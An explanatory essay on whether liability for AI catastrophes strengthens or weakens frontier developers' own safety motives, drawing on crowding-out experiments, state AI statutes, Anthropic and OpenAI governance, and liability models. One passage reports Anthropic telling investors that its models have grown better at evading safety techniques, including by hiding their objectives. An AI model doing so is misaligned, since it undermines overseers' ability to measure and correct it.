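# Does financial liability strengthen or weaken AI developers' own commitment to safety?

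## Safety promises, liability for catastrophe and the idea of motivation crowding

Motivation crowding is the effect of a payment or penalty on the motives people already had. Economists and psychologists call the effect crowding out when the money weakens those motives and crowding in when it strengthens them. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say that making AI safe is part of why they exist. Lawmakers and legal scholars have proposed that such companies pay for any catastrophe their systems cause. Motivation crowding bears on whether the threat of liability would make a safety-minded company more careful or less.

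A company might hold back a new model because the engineers who tested it think it could help an amateur shut down a power grid, and nobody there wants to have caused that. If a legislature then makes the company liable for any disaster the model causes, the finance department may side with the engineers because caution now saves money, and the company may hold the model back for longer. But the law may also lead someone to weigh a disaster as a financial cost against revenue, which nobody at the company had done before. If release would earn $200 million and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 billion disaster, the expected cost is $20 million, and release looks profitable.

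Before the law, the engineers had an intrinsic safety motive, meaning they wanted to avoid causing harm for its own sake, regardless of payment, penalties or reputation. A company holds such a motive, if at all, through its founders, staff, board and charter. Its safety-mission commitment, the stated promise to put safety before profit or speed, is easier to observe but may not reflect the motive. No known study has measured how liability affects either one inside an AI company, so the evidence has to come from other people and other industries.

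### Who pays, and for what

Liability for harm in the United States comes mainly from tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people can sue whoever injured them. The ordinary standard is negligence, under which whoever causes the harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires. A developer can therefore avoid liability by being careful enough, and has reason to ask what a court would count as enough. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so extra care helps only by making a disaster less likely or less severe.

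Damages are the money a court awards to the victim. Most damages compensate for the loss, but a court can add punitive damages when the conduct was bad enough that it wants to punish it and deter others. A fine goes to the state, and a company can owe one even when nobody has been hurt, for instance because it failed to file a report. Legislatures sometimes cap liability, so that the company pays no more than a set amount, however great the harm.

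A company's assets also limit how much it can lose. A firm worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and would lose no more if the damage were ten times greater. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law gives a company no financial reason to guard against the part of a disaster that exceeds what the company is worth. This is a serious gap for AI catastrophes. Any care the company takes beyond that point must come from regulation or from its own motives, so it would matter a good deal if liability weakened those motives.

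### What US law asks of AI developers in late 2026

Ordinary tort law already covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They owe reasonable care to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages computers around the world. The company could well be liable for testing carelessly.

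Other cases are harder to predict. As of 2024, there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Courts might or might not decide that a developer should have foreseen a criminal's misuse of its model, and states could split on the question as they have over gun manufacturers. Strict liability applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. It could conceivably apply to frontier AI, though judges are reluctant to add to that category.

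Three states have added statutes of a different kind. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *SB0315* takes effect the same day, with some of its duties delayed until 2028.

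All three laws are aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Only Illinois will require a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

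These are duties to publish and report. Developers can be fined for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and departures from their own frameworks. The fines are capped at $1 million to $3 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. The New York and Illinois acts give victims no new right to sue, and all three statutes leave existing remedies unchanged. A developer that met every duty and then caused a catastrophe would owe nothing under these laws, and its victims would have to rely on tort.

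The rule about frameworks comes close to the situation crowding theory describes. California's legislature recorded in the bill that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, then imposed a fine for breaking them. A company that used to follow its framework because it had promised to now also does so because the attorney general can sue. Breaking the promise may also make a negligence suit harder to defend, since courts generally treat a company's failure to meet industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

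### From blood donors to public policy

The modern argument about crowding began with *The Gift Relationship* (1971), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He argued that paying for blood damaged people's willingness to give it. Few economists believed this at the time. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, think they had good reason to doubt it, because there was then little hard evidence that concern for others had much influence on behaviour, and even less that money could undermine that concern.

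Psychologists have found evidence that rewards can weaken people's existing motivation. Edward Deci gave students a block puzzle that most of them enjoyed, paid some of them for each solution during one session, and then stopped paying. When they were later left alone with the puzzle and other things to do, the students who had earned money spent less time on it than before. Deci proposed that people like to feel competent and in charge of what they do, and that a reward makes a pastime feel like a job. Later experimenters found a similar effect in children under two, who eagerly fetched objects that an adult could not reach. After adults rewarded them with a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40 percent.

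The Swiss economist Bruno Frey applied the idea to public policy in the 1990s and extended it from rewards to regulations and penalties. A survey he conducted with Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a hazardous facility near their homes when they were offered compensation. An argument about liability needs the extension to penalties, because Titmuss and Deci had studied people who were paid for doing something good, whereas a liable developer loses money for doing harm.

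### Separability, and two sizes of crowding out

Economists usually assumed that an incentive changes behaviour only by changing costs and benefits, and leaves people's other motives alone. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption. The total effect of an incentive is its direct effect plus any effect it has through people's other motives. Under separability, the second effect is zero.

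An experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala shows how to measure that term. They had 192 German students choose how much to contribute to a shared project. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would have contributed 25 units. The students averaged 37, so about 12 units came from something other than self-interest. The experimenters then offered a large bonus to whoever contributed most, which raised the purely self-interested contribution from 25 to 50. If the bonus had left the students' other motives unchanged, average contributions would also have risen by 25 units, to 62, but they rose only to 53. The bonus therefore had a direct effect of +25 and an effect through motives of about −9, for a total of +16.

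That is crowding out, although the bonus still raised contributions. Net crowding out is the stronger case, in which the motive weakens so much that total contributions fall. There is some sign of this in the same experiment. A small bonus barely raised contributions (38 units, against 37 with no bonus). Extending a straight line through the small-bonus and large-bonus results back towards zero suggests that a bonus below about 8 units would have reduced contributions. Nobody tested a bonus that small, and the figure is extrapolated from only two points.

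Bowles and Polanía-Reyes put the distinction into a formula. Let *s* be the size of the incentive and λ₀ the strength of the motive before there was any incentive. Let λ<sub>c</sub> be the change in that motive caused by the mere presence of an incentive, and λ<sub>m</sub> the further change with each added unit of it. When an incentive of size *s* arrives where there was none, the pull towards the good action changes, per unit of incentive, by

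1 + λ₀(λ<sub>c</sub>/*s* + λ<sub>m</sub>).

The 1 in the expression is the direct effect. If the expression is below 1, crowding out has occurred, and if it is below 0, there is net crowding out, meaning that the crowding out is larger than the direct effect. If the expression is above 1, there is crowding in.

If the model carries over to AI developers, it has two implications. First, because λ₀ multiplies everything in the brackets, liability works as the textbooks predict on a developer with no intrinsic safety motive. The more a developer cares to begin with, the more motivation liability can take away, so the companies most exposed to crowding out are those whose safety promises are sincere. Three of the experiments that measured people's motives separately found larger losses among those who started with more. Second, λ<sub>c</sub> is divided by *s*. If the mere presence of a penalty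 reduces motivation, small penalties are the dangerous ones, because they cause the whole loss of motive and provide very little deterrence to offset it.

If developers spend more on safety after a state passes a liability law, that would rule out net crowding out. Some crowding out could still have occurred, because spending might have risen further if the law had not weakened developers' own motivation. Checking this would require an estimate of what developers would have spent under the law with their motivation intact, which is very hard to get outside a laboratory.

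### Fifty experiments and four mechanisms

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected every economic experiment they could find that allowed a test of separability. They found fifty, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, most of them playing games in which one person's choice affects what others earn. Separability failed in every type of game. Crowding out was more common, but crowding in occurred in 31 percent of the studies.

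The reviewers sort the crowding out into four overlapping mechanisms, so the percentages add up to more than a hundred. Few of the experimenters had set out to tell the mechanisms apart, so the sorting rests partly on the reviewers' judgement.

The most frequent cause of crowding out, found in 49 percent of the studies, is a change in how people read the situation. An incentive can lead them to see it as one in which to look after their own interests, and they then stop applying moral habits they would otherwise have applied. In the best-known case, a group of day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and lateness doubled. The worry that a developer's finance department would treat liability as just an expected bill is about the same effect.

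In 29 percent of the studies, the incentive gave people reason to think worse of whoever imposed it. In one game, German students could entrust money to a partner and could also threaten a fine if the partner returned too little. Partners were most generous when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Those investors earned 50 percent more than the ones who made the threat. An AI company might similarly take a liability law as a sign that legislators think it dishonest, and become less cooperative in return.

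A quarter of the studies fit Deci's account, in which people resist being controlled. In the last mechanism, which is slower and appears in 18 percent of the studies, incentives affect which values people learn and keep. The evidence for this is that some effects outlast the incentive. In a Swiss experiment, students who had played under a scheme of rewards and penalties contributed 26 percent less after it ended than students who had never played under it. Sessions of a few hours cannot show how values form over years. Still, if something similar happens in companies, repealing a liability law that had backfired would not immediately restore their original motivation.

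A clear example of crowding in comes from a game Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran with Colombian villagers who live from shared natural resources like the one in the game. With no penalty, they took 44 percent less than pure self-interest would suggest. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 percent less than pure self-interest would suggest given the fine. Raising the fine made almost no further difference. Cárdenas concluded that the fine had worked as a reminder that the resource belonged to everyone. A liability law could similarly strengthen a developer's commitment to safety by marking catastrophe as a wrong done to others, which would be roughly the opposite of what happened in Haifa.

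These experiments used situations in which people already had generous motives, so the share that found crowding out is a poor guide to how common it is in the wider economy. The participants were individuals, often students, playing for modest sums. A company deciding whether to release a model has lawyers, investors and competitors, which none of the games included. There is some evidence from organisations, since hospital stays in Norway got longer after the country introduced fines meant to shorten them. But we cannot tell from one such case what a frontier developer would do.

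A penalty can be justified even where it causes some crowding out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes disagree with Titmuss's followers, who took crowding out as a reason to use incentives less. They compare a lawmaker to a doctor who finds that a drug is weaker than expected. The doctor might stop using it, but might also raise the dose, since the patient is still ill. They think crowding out usually results from what a fine or subsidy means to the people it targets, which depends on who imposes it, the stated reason for it, and whether those people accept that reason as fair.

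## Where a safety motive sits inside an AI company

The people in the crowding experiments made their own choices and bore the cost themselves. When a court orders an AI developer to pay damages, the company pays, and the people who chose to release the model may lose a great deal or nothing. The effect of liability on a safety motive therefore depends on who in the company has that motive, what they get to decide, and how the damages affect them.

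### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. On the cover, the company lists three things its directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2021, according to Willison (2026), the stated aim was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither wording specifies what the directors should do when profit and purpose conflict.

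Anthropic set up a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to guard the balance. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

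The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. It lets them choose the three directors the trust does not pick, whatever the public shareholders want, and they keep that power even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the holding company.

Under Anthropic's published safety framework, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make ordinary release decisions by judging whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead on. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the board and the trust must both approve a release if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. On most releases, then, the motives of two people, one of whom is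 a founder, matter most directly.

### Following a $100 billion judgment

If a court ordered Anthropic to pay $100 billion for a disaster, the finance department would have to deal with it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic could pay the $100 billion, but it would have to find the money for computing power elsewhere.

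Each founder owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company. If the company's value fell by the amount of the judgment, each would lose about $1.4 billion on paper. But the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. A founder who kept that pledge would personally lose about $280 million, and the causes they meant to support would lose the other $1.1 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would lose $5 billion. Because a good part of the penalty would come out of money already promised to charity, a founder might mind it more or might feel less punished by it. Nobody has tested which.

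If a court found the company at fault, the trustees would lose no money, but learning of the finding could still affect them. Directors who own no stock are in nearly the same position, since companies and their insurers usually cover claims against directors. Most researchers own shares, so they would lose some of their savings, though a single researcher's work rarely changes the share price.

The threat of a court judgment would affect people long before any disaster. Investors might pay less for the shares. Lawyers might want to read test results before a release, and for many researchers this would be their only contact with liability at work. Insurance could in principle turn the risk of a remote disaster into a yearly premium, which an insurer would lower for a safer company. This is unlikely to work for the largest disasters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include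 human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Liability may affect people other than those who hold the safety motive, and this influences how much of that motive it crowds out. If liability alarms the finance department and leaves the trustees' concern intact, the company gains a new reason for care and loses little of the old one. If the chief executive had been the main source of caution and sees liability mainly as a number in a forecast, the company could lose more of its original motive.

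### What Anthropic tells investors

In its S-1, Anthropic, which says it exists for safety, warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

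Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company lists even its openness as a risk, telling investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". US securities law explains much of this framing, because it requires companies to describe what could make their shares a bad investment. A company with entirely sincere founders would have to write in much the same terms. The filing is therefore poor evidence of how anyone at Anthropic thinks when deciding on a release, even if someone worried about crowding out would see it as a sign that the company already treats disaster as an expense.

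Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the pressure to play these down came from selling shares and would have existed without any liability law.

### OpenAI's charter and foundation

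OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors and received about 26 percent of its shares.

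The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which is that directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Taken literally, this would exclude liability from those decisions. A director considering a dangerous release could think about the people it might hurt, but not about what hurting them would cost the company. Directors probably couldn't keep the two apart in a real meeting, particularly with a lawyer present.

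OpenAI also differs from Anthropic in who would bear the loss from a judgment. The OpenAI foundation's wealth is largely its stake in the company. At the 2025 shareholding, a $100 billion judgment would cost the foundation about $26 billion that it could otherwise have spent on charitable work. Anthropic's trust owns nothing of value, so it would have no such reason to worry about damages or to protect revenue.

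### How much these structures bind

Critics' best example comes from OpenAI's history. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Although the board had full legal authority to dismiss him, he was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

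Critics expect Anthropic's trust to be similarly weak. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who points out that the trustees have no say over daily decisions, and a former Anthropic employee who doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of a defined class of votes for a year and continue to do so throughout the lawsuit. Members of the public cannot sue over how a Delaware benefit corporation balances its duties, although the form is meant to benefit them.

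Defenders can answer that the structure is valuable because it allows people to act on a safety motive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors in 2022 would have had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he would be a bad owner for a public forum. Directors of a benefit corporation could have refused. At Anthropic, investors who dislike an expensive delay cannot vote the founders out.

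Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders use this freedom. They refused to let the US government use their models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a security risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with bold stands, some at substantial sacrifice, and a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business, but its motive is unclear because the stand may also have won the company admirers and recruits.

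If the governance structures at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly allow leaders to prioritize safety rather than require it, the motive has to come from the leaders themselves. That makes both companies more vulnerable to liability crowding out that motive than a company whose rules forced it to be careful, because little would make up for the leaders' loss of concern.

### Who joins and who stays

Liability could also change a company's motives by changing who works there, even if no individual's feelings change. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explain the idea in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). Some workers care about what their employer is trying to achieve and will work hard for it with smaller financial incentives, so an employer gains by attracting workers who share its aims.

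In their model, a worker's effort equals the chance that a project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, apart from any pay. The employer offers a bonus *b* for success, and the worker chooses effort *b* + θ. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2. If π is 0.8, a worker who doesn't care about the project (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4, and the project has a 40 percent chance of success. A worker with θ = 0.4 gets half that bonus, but the chance of success rises to 60 percent.

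Besley and Ghatak's model could help explain how liability affects safety motivation, though they did not study liability. In the model, a worker's motivation, θ, depends on how well the worker's aims match the employer's. Suppose a liability law leads an AI company to treat safety as a legal problem, with lawyers deciding questions that researchers used to decide. The researchers who cared most would find the work less worthwhile. Some would leave, and the company would replace them with people who came for the pay. The opposite could happen if the law gave safety researchers more influence because management had a financial reason to listen to them. A law that applied equally to all developers would give people little reason to move from one to another, though some might leave the industry.

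Accepting lower pay is the usual sign of a motivated workforce, but it is hard to look for at frontier AI companies, where shares have made many employees rich. Anthropic seems to worry about this. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report, much milder than the headline, that chief executive Dario Amodei feared new hires were not joining for the mission. By November, according to Fortune, the company was asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. That month, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a workforce of true believers, people hoping to profit from the share sale, and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The mix appears to have shifted with the company's wealth, and any study of liability and recruitment would have to account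 for that shift.

People also leave over safety. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). A colleague who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent stayed. Coxon's resignation illustrates how a company can lose someone with a strong safety motive without any change in how the remaining staff feel. He was not protesting against liability, so his resignation is not evidence about it.

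Liability would probably change who works at a company more slowly than it changed how employees felt about safety, and the change in staff would be harder to reverse. Repealing the law would not bring back researchers who had taken other jobs. Separating the two effects would require surveying the same employees before and after a law took effect, and tracking who joined and who left.

### Mission-driven, or profit-maximising?

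All of this assumes that AI companies have a safety motive to lose, which many people doubt. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". In their view, the company's caution is a means to money and influence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower charge in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his pen name, So8res (2026). He argues that if people build a technology they think might kill everyone, and justify it by saying that others would build it less safely, they must do everything in their power to change that situation. He thinks Anthropic's leaders have not.

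A more general objection is that no large company can sustain an intrinsic safety motive, whatever its founders feel, because investors will back whoever earns more. This argument is weaker at Anthropic, where the founders have a controlling share and shareholders cannot replace them. But a company with $800 billion of computing to pay for still needs investors and customers, so its leaders may have the motive and very little room to act on it. If the objection is correct, the risk that liability will crowd out an intrinsic safety motive is not a reason to limit liability.

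Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* describes two sides of a policy dispute. One would treat AI developers as profit-maximisers, use liability to make them pay for the risks they impose, and subsidise innovation openly if it needs help. The other would treat them as public-interest bodies that give away much of the value they create and cannot afford heavy liability. Nottingham sees the attraction of the first view, because under the second a company can "plead mission to dodge liability". But she doubts that the first view describes the industry. Fewer than a hundred people, by her estimate, have the skill to lead the most important research, and she thinks many of them care about more than money. A reader replied that either the company or the public must bear the risk, and that benefit corporations were never meant to reduce what a company owes.

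The reader's point holds even if the founders are sincere. Their sincerity is a reason to design liability so that it does not weaken their concern for safety, but it does not determine who should pay for a disaster. The founders will also eventually leave, and their successors will have the same permission to put safety first but may not want to use it.

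## Liability and a developer who already minds causing harm

Suppose the few people who decide whether to release an AI system mind causing harm, and a new law makes their company pay for some of the harm it causes. The law gives them a financial reason to be careful, but it may also reduce the guilt that made them careful before, because victims who receive damages are better off than those who receive nothing.

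*Legal Liability when Individuals Have Moral Concerns* (Deffains and Fluet, 2009) analyzes how liability for ordinary accidents affects people who already mind causing harm. In its model, the same person decides how careful to be, feels the guilt and pays the damages. At a company like Anthropic, these roles fall partly to different people, so the results apply only roughly.

### Guilt, reputation and the cost of care

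The injurer in the model does something profitable that might cause a loss *L* to somebody else. Care lowers the probability of the accident, *p*, but it costs money, and each further reduction costs more than the last. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *pL*. An injurer who cared only about money and faced no liability would take no care.

Deffains and Fluet add two other motives. People in the model believe that they should not harm others and should compensate anyone they do harm, so they feel guilty about harm they cause and do not pay for. They also want other people to think they have strong morals. The injurer's wellbeing is

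*U* = *y* − *mx* + *re*,

where *y* is its money and *x* is the harm it has caused and not paid for. The moral weight, *m*, is how much the injurer minds a dollar of uncompensated harm to others, relative to a dollar of its own. Someone with *m* = 0.3 minds $100 of uncompensated harm to a stranger as much as losing $30. The last term covers reputation: *e* is other people's estimate of the injurer's *m*, and *r* is how much the injurer values their good opinion.

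In the model, paying a victim a dollar removes only *m* dollars' worth of guilt. Everyone's *m* is below 1, and nobody values a good reputation enough to make up the difference, so nobody compensates victims voluntarily. But people do take some care beforehand, because preventing an accident can cost much less than paying for one.

Leaving reputation aside, an injurer who faces no liability acts as if an accident would cost it *mL*. Now introduce strict liability, and let *k* be the expected share paid, the fraction of the harm the injurer can expect to pay for. (In the original model, *k* is the chance that the victim can prove who caused the harm, after which the injurer pays in full.) The injurer expects to pay *kL* and to feel guilty about the remaining (1 − *k*)*L*. The total weight it puts on the harm is therefore

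*w* = *k* + *m*(1 − *k*).

Liability reduces guilt's contribution from *m* to *m*(1 − *k*), where *m* is the guilt, in dollars, that the injurer feels per dollar of uncompensated harm and *k* is the share of the harm it must pay for. This is crowding out, but the damages more than make up for it, because each dollar the injurer pays replaces *m* dollars' worth of guilt with a full dollar of cost. The weight on victims' losses rises by *k*(1 − *m*), so guilt alone cannot produce net crowding out in this model. Liability has the largest effect on an injurer with no morals and the smallest on one that already minds other people's losses almost as much as its own. A developer with an *m* of 1 would pay its victims without a court order, and liability would not change how careful it was.

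If the injurer always pays in full, *w* is 1 whatever *m* is. Everyone then takes the socially best level of care, with or without a moral motive.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and do not come from Deffains and Fluet. A developer is preparing a release that could cause a disaster costing *L* = $1,000 million. Reducing the chance of disaster to *p* costs *a*(*p* − 1 − ln *p*), with *a* = $10 million. Taking no care costs nothing and makes the disaster certain, while removing the risk entirely would be infinitely expensive. The developer minimises the cost of care plus *wLp*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*(1 − 1/*p*) + *wL* = 0, so

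*p* = *a*/(*a* + *wL*).

| Situation | *m* | *k* | *w* | Spending on care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | $24.7 million | 3.2% |
| Developer expects to pay a tenth | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | $26.6 million | 2.6% |
| Developer always pays in full | 0.3 | 1 | 1.00 | $36.3 million | 1.0% |
| Developer expects to pay a tenth, and minds harm less | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | $24.0 million | 3.4% |

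The first three rows follow the model, in which more liability brings more care. The last row drops the model's assumption that the law leaves *m* unchanged, and lets the law reduce *m* from 0.3 to 0.2. The developer then spends less on care than it did with no law, which is net crowding out. With these numbers, the law reduces care if *m* falls below about 0.22.

A developer that always paid in full for the harm it caused could lose its moral motive completely and still take the same care, because *w* would remain 1. Losing that motive is dangerous when the developer expects to pay for only a small part of the harm, as is usual with very large disasters.

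### Stigma and the legal standard

Liability can weaken another reason to take care, the fear of stigma. When people learn that someone has caused an accident, they suspect carelessness and think less of that person's morals. But liability makes selfish people behave more like conscientious ones, so an accident is weaker evidence of bad character. If everyone who causes harm always pays for it in full, they all take the same care, and whether one of them causes an accident depends only on luck.

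If enforcement is already strong, making it slightly stronger can reduce care, because the stigma may shrink faster than the expected damages grow. Some people may take more care than is socially best when enforcement falls just short of perfect. But Deffains and Fluet prove that everyone takes more care under strict liability than with no liability, as long as their part in an accident is at least as likely to become public under strict liability as without it.

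Under negligence, the expected bill jumps from nothing to the full harm as soon as care falls short of the legal standard. This can lead people to meet the standard even when enforcement is patchy. In the invented example, the best level of care leaves a 1.0 percent chance of disaster. If courts set the standard there, a developer with no morals and no concern for its reputation would meet it as long as it expected to pay for at least 37 percent of the harm after falling short. Under strict liability with the same expected share, that developer would leave a 2.6 percent chance of disaster. The share needed to make a developer meet the negligence standard falls to 31 percent if its *m* is 0.2 and 28 percent if its *m* is 0.3. Above 37 percent, a developer that lost its moral motive would still take the same care.

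Concern for reputation strengthens the incentive to meet the legal standard of care. If nearly everyone meets it, a negligence verdict marks the defendant as someone with no morals, and even people without morals will comply to avoid that reputation. In the journal version of their paper, Deffains and Fluet (2013) count this as crowding in, because the wish for a good reputation influences behavior more under the law than it did before.

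In *The Role of Social Image Concerns in the Design of Legal Regimes* (2013), Deffains and Fluet extend the argument to injurers who cannot pay in full or whose victims do not always sue. They conclude that negligence generally makes better use of reputation than strict liability does. The public learns from a negligence verdict that the defendant was careless, but from a strict liability verdict only that the defendant caused harm. In *Social Norms and Legal Design* (2015), they find that fault-based rules also tend to make better use of people's wish to think well of themselves.

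All this assumes that courts know the right level of care. Nobody yet knows that level for frontier AI, and the state laws leave developers to write their own safety frameworks. A standard could also change what people feel guilty about. Deffains and Fluet consider people who feel no guilt about an accident if they met the legal standard. They find that this makes society better off when the standard is right, because it spares careful people pointless guilt. But if the standard were too lax, a developer whose engineers would have taken more care on their own might stop at what the law required.

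### Does liability change how much people mind?

The main result depends on *m* staying the same when the law changes. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, tested this on 196 people in Quebec and Strasbourg. They put participants in anonymous groups of four, reshuffled the groups every round, and gave everyone 20 points at the start of a round. Each participant then chose between an action that earned 6 points and affected nobody else, and one that earned more but made each of the other three players lose 4 points, or 12 in total. In the instructions, the researchers called these actions Y and X and never suggested that anyone should avoid the harmful one.

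In situations A, B, C and D, the harmful action earned the player 14, 16, 20 and 22 points respectively. A random draw that only the player could see determined the situation. The harmful action earned the player 8, 10, 14 and 16 points more than the harmless one, while the others lost 12. Causing harm therefore left the group worse off in A and B and better off in C and D.

Each participant played under one of five legal regimes. With no law, victims bore their own losses. Under full strict liability, players who caused harm always repaid the 12 points. Under full negligence, they repaid the points only in A and B, where causing harm left the group worse off. The other two regimes used the same strict liability and negligence rules, but a player who owed damages had a 50 percent chance of not having to pay. Expected damages were then only 6 points, so a selfish player would still have chosen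 to cause harm every time.

Percentage of choices that were harmful:

| Legal regime | A (group loses 4) | B (group loses 2) | C (group gains 2) | D (group gains 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 88.2 | 96.9 | about 99 | about 99 |
| Strict liability, half enforced | 41.8 | 63.9 | 83.7 | 96.8 |
| Negligence, half enforced | 54.3 | 75.2 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Strict liability, fully enforced | 9.5 | 18.3 | 83.2 | 91.3 |
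| Negligence, fully enforced | 15.0 | 15.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 |

(The no-law figures for C and D are an estimate from the overall rate of 95.8 percent.)

Half-enforced liability worked much better than it would have if the players had been purely selfish. In situation A, 58 percent of choices under strict liability were harmless, against 12 percent with no law. Some of this improvement is predicted even if *m*, the weight a player gives to uncompensated harm to others, stays fixed, so the result does not show that liability changed anyone's morals. With no law, a player in situation A had to give up 8 points to spare the others 12, so only someone with an *m* above two-thirds would choose the harmless option. Half-enforced strict liability reduced the expected sacrifice to 2 points and the expected uncompensated harm to 6, so an *m* above one-third was enough.

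The researchers therefore estimated the weight players put on other people's uncompensated losses, which is the same quantity as *m*. The weight was 28 percent with no law, 37 percent under negligence and 50 percent under strict liability. When they allowed for differences between individual players, the estimates were about 25, 53 and 57 percent, and the gap between the two liability rules was no longer statistically significant. In both sets of estimates, liability increased players' moral concern.

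In the invented example, an increase in *m* from 0.28 to 0.50 would lower the chance of disaster more than the damages themselves would. If the developer expected to pay a tenth of the harm and *m* rose to 0.50, the chance of disaster would fall from 3.4 percent to 1.8 percent. If *m* stayed at 0.28, it would fall only to 2.8 percent.

But the experiment did not include liability that weak, since players faced at least a 50 percent chance of repaying everything. The estimate for strict liability depends on the half-enforced group, because full enforcement left no uncompensated losses for players to care about. The researchers could not say why the weight rose. Liability may have drawn players' attention to the harm or led them to think that causing it was wrong, or they may have expected others to behave better and wanted to do the same.

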